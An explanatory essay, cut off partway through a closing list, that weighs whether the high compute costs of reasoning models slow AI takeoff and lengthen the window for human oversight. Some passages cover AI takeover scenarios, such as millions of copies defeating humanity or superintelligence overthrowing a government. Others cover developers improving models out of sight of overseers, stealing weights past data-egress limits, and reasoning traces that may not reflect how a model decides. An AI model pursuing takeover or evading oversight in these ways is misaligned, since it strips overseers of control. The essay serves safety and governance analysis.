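# What the compute costs of reasoning-model gains imply for takeoff speed and oversight windows

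## What is being paid for, and what takeoff speed and oversight window mean

A reasoning model is an AI language model that writes out its working at length before it answers a question or takes an action. OpenAI released the first one to the public in September 2024, and much of AI's progress since then has come from such models. They use a great deal of computation ("compute"), both in training and each time someone gives them a task. Some analysts conclude that AI will therefore advance more gradually, giving people more time to check each new system. Others think the costs fall too fast to slow progress in this way, or matter too little to a rich developer.

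### From pretraining to reasoning models

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. For years, developers improved models mainly by doing more pretraining. Engineers measure the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, puts GPT-2 at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, roughly seventy times more for each generation.

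Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Grading is difficult when it takes judgement, as with an essay. But a machine can mark a maths problem with a known answer, or run a program against a set of tests, millions of times without supervision, which is why maths and coding improved first. Most of the compute in this stage probably goes into producing the attempts. The writer Gwern, commenting under the post *Scaling inference*, said that adjusting the model takes little compute by comparison.

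In a reasoning model, RL trains the chain of thought, the working the model writes before its answer. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces the idea to an older trick, known to users since 2022, of telling a model to think step by step. This helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so writing more tokens lets it do more arithmetic on the problem and keep intermediate results. RL trains the model to do this well. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says the first results that convinced the company it could scale up this training came in mid-2023.

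OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 to the public on September 12, 2024. On the AIME, a competition for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, up from 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, and to 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 attempts.

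Those last three scores all come from the same finished model, run with different amounts of inference compute. Inference compute is the computation spent running a trained model on a task, and it grows with the number of tokens the model produces. A finished model therefore no longer has a single level of ability. *The Inference Gap*, a paper on regulation, uses this to criticise rules that judge a system by its training alone.

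So developers can spend money on two new things, which Ord describes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* as training the model to reason better and letting it think for longer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by Ord, compares this to an employer choosing between giving staff more years of training and giving them more time for each job. Developers have done both at once. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports another tenfold increase in both training compute and reasoning at the time of use for o3, the successor to o1.

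### Reading a logarithmic axis

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of AIME accuracy, one plotted against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used for thinking during the test. In both, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line. But the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute by a fixed factor, usually ten on such axes, rather than adding a fixed amount.

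If a hypothetical model scores 20% with 1 unit of compute, 40% with 10 units, 60% with 100 and 80% with 1,000, its scores form a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The first 20-point gain takes 9 extra units, the second 90 and the third 900, so each gain takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before.

OpenAI left the numbers off its compute axis, so an outsider can measure the slopes but cannot calculate the cost. The straight lines are only weak evidence of a clever method. Ord's essay on these charts points to an experiment called Large Language Monkeys, in which researchers ran ordinary models hundreds or thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. Their results also look roughly straight between about 20% and 80%, before the curve flattens because no test score can pass 100%. Ord guesses that o1 does better than this brute-force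 approach, but the published charts are not enough to confirm this. A steeper line or a higher ceiling would be more convincing evidence of progress. A line that only moves to the left means the same results for a fixed fraction of the compute, which is welcome, but each further gain still takes ten times as much compute as the last.

A logarithmic compute axis also doesn't show how long each tenfold increase takes. In early 2025 Ord, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that training compute was growing about 4 times a year, while better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year. Together, these are like having 12 times as much compute each year. At that pace a tenfold step takes about eleven months, and the fourth step takes no longer than the first. A field can therefore get very poor returns on its spending and still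 make steady progress over time, as long as spending and algorithms keep improving results at this pace.

### Paying once and paying every time

The basic equation for what a model costs over its life is short:

total cost = training cost + (number of uses × cost per use)

Suppose, using artificially small numbers, that training a model costs $1,000 and each use costs $1. The developer can improve the model either by doubling its spending on training or by letting the model reason thirty times longer on every task.

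| | Total for 1,000 uses | Per use | Total for 10,000 uses | Per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | $2,000 | $2.00 | $11,000 | $1.10 |
| Training cost doubled | $3,000 | $3.00 | $12,000 | $1.20 |
| Cost per use × 30 | $31,000 | $31.00 | $301,000 | $30.10 |

When ten times as many users share the extra training cost, each user's share becomes very small. The cost of thinking per user barely changes, because each user pays for it in full. For a company that wants only one very good answer, longer thinking is cheaper than more training. Thinking thirty times longer on that task costs it $29 more, while doubling the training costs $1,000.

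Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) writes the same equation in terms of compute:

C ≈ ND + C_post-training + dNI

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), D is the number of tokens it reads in pretraining, d is the number of times people use it, and I is the number of tokens it writes each time. The formula leaves out small constants. With rough values for a model of GPT-4's class, N = 10^12, D = 10^13 and I = 1,000, pretraining comes to 10^25 and one answer to 10^15, so the total compute used for answers passes that used for pretraining after ten billion answers. If every answer were thirty times longer, this would happen after about 330 million.

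The two kinds of cost are less separate than they look in the table. N appears in both terms, so a bigger model also costs more each time it runs. In the standard recipe, ten times the pretraining compute means about three times the parameters, and so about three times the cost per token. RL is counted as a training cost, but much of its benefit comes from teaching the model to make good use of longer outputs, which add to the cost of each use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord about the source of this benefit. A developer can also turn a cost per use into a one-off cost through a form of distillation. The developer runs an expensive model on many problems in private, then trains the next model on the best solutions so that it can solve such problems with less thinking.

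A rising cost per use is not always a bad sign. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now take on jobs that would take a person much longer than the jobs they did before, and longer jobs need more tokens. If the AI still costs, say, a tenth of what a person would be paid for the same job, the higher cost doesn't make it less worth using. The increase is worrying when the AI's cost rises as a share of the human wage for the same job, because that can continue only until the human is cheaper.

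### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly, in calendar time, AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic account of it in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

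"Slow" now refers to a much shorter period than it did then. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra describes a "slow" view in which the world goes from fully automated science to something unrecognisable within years, and a "fast" view in which that step takes months or less. Because nobody can say exactly when AI "matches experts", some forecasters measure a proxy. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson estimates the time from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He gives a 50% chance that it takes less than three years and about a 10% chance that it takes less than three months.

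Much of the older literature also uses "slow" to mean gradual, or without sudden jumps. For example, under the AI researcher Paul Christiano's well-known definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This describes the shape of the growth curve, which can be both smooth and steep. If AI improved a little every week and went from expert level to far beyond it in eight months, the takeoff would be gradual but, by present standards, fast. A takeoff could also be slow and sudden, if AI stayed at expert level for five years and then improved abruptly.

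Raemon argues in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner, because AI is already helping to build better AI along the way. In the comments on *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, a 2024 post on o1's cost, readers argued over whether the title meant slower or smoother. From here on, "slow" means long in calendar time and "gradual" means without jumps. High costs could make takeoff slow without making it gradual, or the reverse.

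### The oversight window

People who want to keep AI safe need time to test each system, understand what it does and correct what is wrong with it. The oversight window is the time they have to do this for one generation of AI before it is in wide use or a stronger generation replaces it.

The interval between model generations and the cost lag together set the length of the oversight window. The cost lag is the time between the first demonstration of a capability at a high price and its availability at a price that allows wide use. To use an example from Epoch AI, suppose the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does the job for $50,000. If prices fall tenfold a year, the top of the range that Epoch AI thinks likely, the job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. For a buyer who would pay $500, the cost lag is two years. In general, the lag in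 years is log(starting price ÷ price the buyer would pay) ÷ log(factor by which the price falls each year).

Estimates of both the cost gap and the rate at which costs fall can be unreliable. In January 2025 Ord noted that o3, at its most expensive setting, cost about $3,000 to solve a visual puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. If costs fell 4 times a year, closing that thousandfold gap would take five years. At Epoch AI's later estimate of 5 to 10 times a year, it would take three to just over four years. The benchmark's organisers then raised their estimate for o3's cheaper setting from $20 to $200 a puzzle, and Ord (2025) presumed that the cost at the more expensive setting had risen to $30,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, that correction would add a year to the lag.

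The oversight window closes when the capability becomes cheap or a stronger model arrives, whichever comes first. If a developer demonstrates a model in January with a cost lag of two years, and a stronger model follows in July, people have six months with the first model while it is the strongest. The remaining eighteen months still have some value because the old capability stays too expensive for mass use, although a price of $50,000 does not stop anyone willing to pay it. The cost lag measures how long the capability takes to become cheap, and the cheap version is often a different, smaller model trained on the original's outputs. Epoch AI finds heavily distilled models more brittle, so tests on the expensive original may not apply to the cheap version.

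An overhang, the opposite of a cost lag, is unused potential that permits a sudden jump once somebody uses it. Writers use the word so loosely that *Taboo "compute overhang"* recommends they define it or drop it. In the version AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes, enough chips to run many powerful systems already exist when the software arrives, so the first such system is soon one of many. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* covers the case where a new algorithm suddenly gets far more out of existing machines.

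The obvious source of an overhang in AI is the training run, because the chips that trained a model can run it the next day. *Scaling inference* quotes an earlier estimate that the compute used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year each. Such numbers fall when models use more compute to reason. If each task needs a hundred times more inference compute, the same chips can handle one per cent as many tasks.

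If gains in ability are this expensive, AI may advance more slowly, and people may have longer to check it. Whether the cut lasts depends on how fast the costs fall, and whether it matters depends on what a developer can do with the copies it can afford.

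## The case that high compute costs slow takeoff and give more time

Toby Ord has made the fullest case that the cost of reasoning models will slow AI down, in a series of essays that began in early 2025. Two posts on the forum LessWrong reached similar conclusions, one soon after OpenAI announced o1 and the other in January 2025. Put together, their argument has five steps:

1. Each further gain in ability takes several times as much compute as the one before.
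2. RL gives a poor return on that compute.
3. Pretraining has stalled, so developers cannot go back to it for large gains.
4. Developers must therefore buy most further gains with longer thinking, and progress can go no faster than the growth of the compute supply allows.
5. The first systems to match human experts will therefore be few and expensive.

The main evidence that gains need exponentially more compute comes from OpenAI's charts, where performance rises in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic scale. Those charts show how much compute one model needs at one moment. But, as Epoch AI points out, the price of any given ability then falls quickly. Costs at the frontier therefore stay high only if developers raise their spending per task faster than prices fall.

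Ord's low opinion of RL comes from comparing the slopes of the same charts. He estimates that a developer must multiply RL compute by 10,000 to gain as much as 100 times more thinking would give. The early gains required little extra compute, because RL started at around 1% of the compute used for pretraining and a tenfold increase hardly changed the total. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading developers were close to that point. But most of the slopes come from a single company's charts, and Epoch AI considers the data thin. Training curves from other developers, on tasks other than competition maths, would test the estimate much better.

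The evidence that pretraining had stalled was mostly second-hand. In late 2024, unnamed employees at leading developers told reporters that models with far more pretraining than GPT-4 were only modestly better, possibly because the companies were running out of good text. In a February 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord therefore imagined pretrained models stuck at about the level of GPT-4. Eight months later, he revised the essay as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) and moved the plateau to about the level of GPT-5. The claim that pretraining has stalled now depends on how much models have improved since then from larger pretraining runs.

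Ord concluded that with pretraining stalled and RL near its limit, developers may no longer have a good way to make models cleverer by adding compute. The remaining option is to give a model more time on each problem.

The pace of AI progress would then depend on how fast developers can add chips and make their algorithms more efficient. At the rates Ord assumed in early 2025, a tenfold step takes eleven months, or twenty months without algorithmic gains. If compute growth also slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, the step would take forty months. The size of the slowdown therefore depends heavily on algorithmic progress, which the five steps leave out.

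In *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, Ord predicts that progress will slow appreciably from 2027 onwards, but not stop, with scaling "maybe half as big a deal" as before. Ord doesn't expect the slowdown sooner because developers still had room to increase RL compute about a hundredfold. Ord also warns that tests which ignore cost may not show the slowdown, because developers can keep scores rising by spending more on each task. Rising scores would therefore be weak evidence against the prediction.

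A comparison with human wages is evidence against the claim that the first human-level systems will be expensive. The LessWrong post *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...* used data from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. It found that successive frontier models had not become more expensive relative to human labour. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months. The first human-level system could still be expensive, but that would break with this trend.

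### From a million copies to ten thousand

Earlier takeoff scenarios assumed that human-level AI would take little compute to run once trained. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, relies on this assumption in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, where several hundred million copies run at once, over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google. He argues that their numbers, speed and coordination would be enough to defeat humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. More recently, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, assumed in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used for training could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

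Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000,000 copies of a model at ordinary effort. If the model reaches some new ability only by writing 100 times as many tokens, each task takes 100 times the compute. The company can then run

1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000 copies

with that ability. It could also keep all million copies running and accept that each takes 100 times longer, which Ord treats in a footnote to the Forethought essay as roughly equivalent. If an ordinary copy works at 10 times human speed, 10,000 copies do 100,000 human-days of work each day. A million copies at a tenth of human speed do the same amount. Without the extra tokens, the company would have had ten million human-days of work. For a single long chain of thought, the slower version is the more realistic one, because the model writes its tokens in order and extra chips cannot make it finish a hundred times sooner.

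Ord compares this with a model that reached the same ability through pretraining, and says the company could use the reasoning model on only 1% as many tasks. That overstates the gap, because the pretrained model would also need more compute to run. Ord's own rule of thumb equates 100 times more thinking with about 25 times more pretraining. In the standard recipe, 25 times the pretraining means about five times the parameters, so the same chips could run 200,000 copies of the pretrained model. The company that relies on longer thinking can run a twentieth as many copies, which is still a large reduction.

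Heavy inference shrinks the overhang. Using o3's price as a guide, the January 2025 LessWrong post calls Karnofsky's scenario much less plausible. The post describes becoming less worried about a vast number of human-level AIs and slightly more worried about AI that thinks better than any person.

The running cost also affects how quickly the company can add more copies. Suppose an AI worker costs $1 an hour to run and an hour of its work sells for $50. The company can spend the profit on more chips, run more copies and earn more. If the running cost rises a hundredfold, the company loses $50 an hour and has no profit to reinvest. Ord thinks there may be an initial period in which human-level AI costs more than the people it could replace.

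Developers would use extra compute unevenly, perhaps 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep maths problem and nothing extra on a question that needs only intuition. According to Ord, longer thinking helps most when a machine can check the answer, or when people also need a long time to do the task. Human-level ability would therefore reach some jobs well before others, and rich customers would get it first. In early 2025 OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference compute.

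Ord expects the industry to change too. A huge customer base would be less of an advantage, which may leave more room for smaller firms. Developers can also spread inference across many sites instead of one enormous data centre, so governments would find it harder to follow AI development by watching the largest data centres. Laws that pick out models by their training compute would cover less of the risk, though *Beyond Training* (2026) reports growing agreement that they remain useful for initial screening.

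### Stolen and published models

In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that heavy inference makes a model's weights, the parameters someone needs to run it, less worth stealing. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which is most of the total cost for anyone running the model on the scale of a large AI company. Ord applies the same reasoning to open-weight models, which anyone can download. If users need vast amounts of compute to get good results, such models are less useful to honest users and less dangerous in the hands of malicious ones.

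In the October version, Ord weakened both claims with the word "somewhat" and added an exception for thieves who want only a few good answers, such as information that would help them get a chemical or biological weapon. Paying 100 times more for ten answers would hardly stop them. Longer thinking would help them, because it makes more models good enough for the purpose.

According to the January 2025 post, companies may find it harder to protect the weights of reasoning models. One proposed defence is to limit how much data can leave a data centre, but a model that gets its ability from longer thinking may have fewer parameters, and a smaller file is easier to smuggle out under such a limit. The author still expected the overall danger to fall because few groups could afford to run a stolen model at full strength. If a state stole one, the country with the most chips and electricity would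 have the advantage.

### How the oversight window would lengthen

If a new ability is scarce and expensive at first, people have time to examine it before it becomes widespread. Ord suggests that safety researchers could study the first human-level systems, and world leaders could see demonstrations, before those systems transformed society. A high initial price also helps people see what is coming. If a company offers an AI that does an accountant's job for three times an accountant's salary, anyone can watch the price fall and estimate when the AI will become cheaper than an accountant.

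The delay may not last long. If chips for running models and algorithmic efficiency together improved 12-fold a year, the rate in Ord's early figures for training, the company with 10,000 copies could run a million again in a little under two years.

In the discussion of the 2024 LessWrong post on o1, its defenders describe another benefit. If longer thinking can stand in for more training, a developer can preview its next model by giving the current one 100 times more compute. For example, to learn whether the next model could design a biological weapon, the developer could ask the current model, whose safety it has already tested, to try with the extra compute. If it fails, the next model will probably fail with ordinary compute too. The developer would then encounter new dangers gradually in a model it knows, rather than many at once in a newly trained one.

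Other readers objected that giving a model 100 times the compute to find out whether it is dangerous may itself be dangerous. One also pointed out that no amount of thinking would let GPT-2 solve the AIME. If a current model has a similar ceiling, its failure is poor evidence about what the next model can do.

Longer chains of thought also give overseers more of the model's reasoning to read. According to the January 2025 post, this is a major advantage as long as developers keep models reasoning in ordinary language and the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answers.

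These benefits mostly require developers to sell the expensive version or at least show it to outsiders. Ord's case for them assumes developers spend the extra compute on customers' tasks. If they instead spend it on training the next model, Ord expects outsiders to know less about the best systems and thinks progress could speed up.

### More gradual, or slower?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter suggested that costly inference would leave developers with tens or hundreds of thousands of top AI researchers instead of millions, and that this could slow takeoff somewhat. Another replied that it would make takeoff more gradual, because longer thinking gives people abilities they would otherwise have to wait for. A developer that expects a model to do some job cheaply in two years may be able to get it done today at great expense.

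The reply links to an older argument, *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*. Suppose that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, takes a fixed amount of research. In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems help with that research, as Raemon pointed out. They also attract investment and free people from other jobs to work on AI. In a sudden takeoff, AI gives little of this help until the end, so researchers take longer to build AGI.

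The claim about timelines depends on more assumptions than its title suggests. One commenter supposes that half-capable AI arrives in ten years whether takeoff is sudden or gradual. AGI then arrives that same year if takeoff is sudden, and in fifteen years if it is gradual. Help from weaker systems shortens the gradual path to twelve and a half years, which is still later than in the sudden case. Another notes that extra investment doesn't make AGI arrive sooner if AI developers already have as much as they can use.

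How much time high compute costs give depends largely on whether the expensive version of an ability makes the cheap version arrive sooner. Suppose an ability would have become cheap in 2030, but letting a reasoning model think longer makes it available at a high price in 2028. If the early copies do not speed up research, people gain two years to study the system before mass use. If the developer uses those copies for AI research and the cheap version arrives in 2029, people have one year to study the system and lose a year of preparation for mass use.

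*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends accepting an earlier takeoff in exchange for a slower one. It argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because people can test a system that exists but can only guess what a future one will be like. The trade is worth making only if the extra safety outweighs the disadvantages of reaching takeoff sooner, and that depends on how much research the early copies can do. Ten thousand copies are too few to replace much of a country's workforce, but a developer could set all of them to work on its next model.

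## The case that high compute costs do not prevent a fast takeoff

High running costs slow takeoff only if they last and keep the developer from using its own best models. Several writers doubt one of these conditions, though not all of them expect a fast takeoff. Epoch AI argues only that the costs are temporary. Tom Davidson argues that better algorithms can substitute for much of the extra hardware. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks today's pretrained models may already be good enough to train into AI that outdoes human AI researchers. Ord describes a way for developers to take abilities that depend on expensive reasoning and make them cheap to run, which worries him.

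### Costs that do not last

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that a hard new task is expensive at first, but objects that Ord's cost comparison covers only models that were the best available when they came out. A year later, the same ability costs less because smaller models have caught up, newer ones use fewer tokens, and better chips and software make each token cheaper. Anthropic, for instance, made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out any reasoning, although that may require larger models, which cost more per token.

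If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, a hundredfold increase in cost would be offset in two to three years. That is still too slow for a takeoff lasting months, which would require the developer either to cut the cost much faster than the general trend or to find an immediate use for the expensive version.

### Turning long thinking into quick answers

A developer can cut the cost by using long thinking to train the next model:

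1. The developer gives its current model a large set of problems and lets it think for a long time, or make many attempts, at each one.
2. A checker picks out the attempts that reached a right answer, and the developer removes the dead ends from them.
3. The developer trains the next model on these solutions, so that it reaches such answers quickly.
4. The new model thinks for a long time about harder problems, and the cycle repeats.

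Researchers call the long thinking "amplification", because it makes the model perform better than it ordinarily does. They call the training "distillation", and the whole cycle "iterated distillation and amplification". Paul Christiano proposed the cycle in 2017 for AI safety work, and two other groups arrived at it independently.

Suppose a model solves one kind of problem once in 100 attempts and each attempt costs $1, so a right answer costs about $100. The developer spends $2 million collecting right answers to 20,000 such problems and trains the next model on them. If the new model succeeds once in five attempts, a right answer now costs every user $5. Suppose the training also made the model twenty times more likely to solve a harder kind of problem, which the old model solved once in 10,000 attempts. The developer can then collect those answers for $500 each instead of $10,000 and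 train on them too. If the training helps only with the kind of problem the developer collected, answers to those problems still get cheaper, but answers to the harder problems still cost $10,000 each and the cycle stops.

The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind described in 2017. DeepMind started with a network with random parameters. For any position, the network produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. In each round, the network played 25,000 games against itself. Before every move, a search program ran the network thousands of times to explore likely moves and replies, which led to much better play than the network could produce alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the eventual winner. The improved network guided the search in the next round, so the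 search improved too.

AlphaGo Zero was stronger after 36 hours of training than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it had beaten that version 100 games to none. DeepMind trained it for 40 days and 29 million games. Ord calculates from these figures that training took about 1,160 rounds, or one every fifty minutes.

AlphaGo Zero finished with an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without any search, the final network still rated 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. Training had therefore made professional-level play possible with very little compute per move, while superhuman play still needed some search. Under the standard Elo formula, the network alone would have won only about one game in fifty against AlphaGo Lee.

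In the Forethought essay, Ord imagines running the same cycle on a language model, starting from GPT-4o. Each round might take much less time than a new pretraining run, and the final model could be very capable even without long thinking. In a more modest version, the developer adds the best solutions to its pretraining text. This would help if developers lack good text. The web holds about thirty times more unused text than a model of GPT-4's class needs, yet court documents show that Meta's Llama 3 team turned to a pirated library of books because it could not reach GPT-4's level without them.

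Go also differs from most work in that its rules determine who won. Proofs and programs come close to this, because a machine can check them. For essays, Ord suggests generating many, editing them over several rounds and keeping the most original and least faulty. But someone or something has to judge them, and the cycle cannot reliably improve a model beyond what the judge can recognise as better. Ord therefore thinks the method might produce superhuman ability in areas such as maths and coding without doing so in every area.

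Ord says the cycle could also fail if it levels off after a few rounds, needs a larger model each time, or takes years of engineering. In October 2025 he added that nobody had yet seen a developer make it work for language models, which "should give pause". OpenAI reportedly trained o3 on many runs of o1, but that would be only one round of the cycle, far fewer than a thousand.

### Progress out of sight

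If the cycle works, high running costs become a reason to keep a model private. Gwern argued this in January 2025, in a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the LessWrong post that cast doubt on Karnofsky's scenario. Gwern wrote that much of the value of a model like o1 lies in producing training data for its successor. A developer whose model costs 1,000 times too much to sell can use its chips to distill it into a better model that costs 100 times too much, then one that costs ten times too much, and then one at the ordinary price. Gwern imagined developers producing a smarter model every three to six months. If each cycle also cut the cost tenfold, the model would reach the ordinary price in nine to eighteen months, compared with at least three years at Epoch AI's rate.

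Gwern's evidence was mostly circumstantial. It included Anthropic's apparent decision to keep a large model private and distil it into a small one, and the price of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's reasoning model, which was about a twentieth of o1's. Gwern also acknowledged that this kind of training might raise benchmark scores once and then stop helping.

Ord shares the worry that a company could make its best models much more capable without anyone outside knowing. Under the EU's AI Act, inference used during training counts towards the compute threshold, but the threshold brings oversight only once the developer puts the model on the EU market. Until release, outsiders could examine only what the developer chose to show them. The public and politicians could not try the model, so they would have less reason to prepare, and its release would shock them more. Ord concludes that governments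 should require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future.

Even when a company invites an investigation, outsiders can be left with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the investigators' main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

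### The developer as its own first customer

One reader commenting on *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* argued that an AI company is best placed to put a super-clever AI to work on the company's own tasks. Another suggested that a developer could use a very expensive model to discover a way to build AI with hundreds or thousands of times less compute. Poor returns on compute make such a discovery more valuable. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points to a test score, a method that is 100 times more efficient adds 40 points at once, without the developer buying more chips.

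A high price per task may matter little when the task is AI research, because a developer can use a discovery in every later model. If a developer plans to spend $10 billion on compute next year, a method that gives the same results for 10% less is worth about $1 billion to it. At $50,000 per attempt, it could pay for 20,000 attempts to find such a method before losing money. An accountancy firm would refuse to pay $50,000 for a tax return, because it can use each return only once.

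Outside AI research, too, even the initial price should be compared with the cost of a human doing the task, a point Epoch AI credits to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. A reader of the 2024 post on o1 made a rough comparison of the two. If a person thinks at one token a second for eight hours a day, a million tokens take about a month. At the time, a million tokens from a large open-weight model cost $5. Even if an AI needed a thousand times as many tokens for a hard task, it would do a month's human thinking for $5,000, less than a good AI researcher earns in a month.

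The comparison favors the AI, because a token from a weak model is less useful than the equivalent amount of expert thought. Another reader pointed out that unlimited tokens from GPT-3 would be of little use. Even a developer that can afford the compute may have to wait for the answer, unless it can split the problem into parts and work on them in parallel. At 100 tokens a second, a single chain of a billion tokens takes almost four months to generate.

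Running AI researchers also takes up chips that the developer could use to serve customers or run experiments. In *Dylan Patel* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with the chip analyst of that name, the two discussed developers moving compute from customers to training as AI gets closer to improving itself. That would reduce the delay Ord hopes for, because the developer would use the expensive version for its own research before the public had much chance to use it.

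### Better algorithms and existing models

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson considers the objection that AI researchers might still run short of compute for their experiments. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress in which AI improves AI algorithms without needing more chips. Davidson replies that research depends on the number of experiments, and better algorithms raise that number. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed for a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. AI researchers could also learn from smaller experiments or stop unpromising ones early, and Davidson thinks only one such route has to work. Even so, he gives a 10–40% chance that software alone multiplies effective training compute by 100,000 or more in under a year.

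How far algorithms can replace compute depends partly on what "algorithmic progress" consists of. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of it may be better data, and much of the measured gain may come from a few methods that help more in larger training runs. Methods that help only in very large runs cannot replace the compute those runs require. Better data gives more support to the case for a fast takeoff, because having models reason at length is one way to produce it.

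In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project find it plausible that developers could turn existing pretrained models into a "superhuman AI researcher" relatively efficiently, using only RL and other later training. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had proposed that developers agree not to push pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a pretrained model predicts unseen text, below a common limit until they could better understand and monitor AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover support a limit but doubt it would be enough, because the superhuman researcher could most likely build still smarter AI despite it.

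*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI than on the world's best human researchers working without it. If Larsen and colleagues are right, a stall in pretraining would not prevent a fast takeoff. But their claim is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and it is hard to reconcile with Ord's estimate that RL gives very poor returns.

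They also describe an overhang that expensive inference does not shrink. If developers agreed to stop training stronger models but kept looking for better algorithms, they would build up unused discoveries. A company that broke the agreement, or anyone who stole the discoveries, could then catch up very quickly.

### What the fast view has to show

This case depends on distillation continuing to work at the frontier. Most of the evidence concerns small models catching up with older, larger ones, which reduces the compute needed for known abilities but does not create new ones. For a fast takeoff, the frontier model must learn to do quickly what its predecessor could do only slowly, then use long thinking to go further. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and that very small models may never have strong general abilities.

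The gains developers make in private must also compound faster than the compute supply grows. The most direct evidence so far comes from METR, which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason, and tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

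Doubling the pace of overall progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. At the rates Ord assumed, compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, for a combined twelvefold. Twice that pace is 12 × 12, or 144-fold, a year. If compute still grows only fourfold, algorithms must improve 36-fold, which is a little over three times their old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a range of two to three times for this speedup. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

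For the same reason, AI's help must keep growing just to hold the new pace. One doubling therefore does not prove compounding, though METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Christiano, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%.

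### The points in dispute

1. **Returns on RL.** Ord thinks extra RL compute buys far less than extra thinking. Larsen and colleagues think later training alone may be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher.
2. **The source of recent gains.** If they came mainly from raising RL spending from almost nothing, they should slow once RL takes up much of the training budget. Gains from AI-assisted research could continue.
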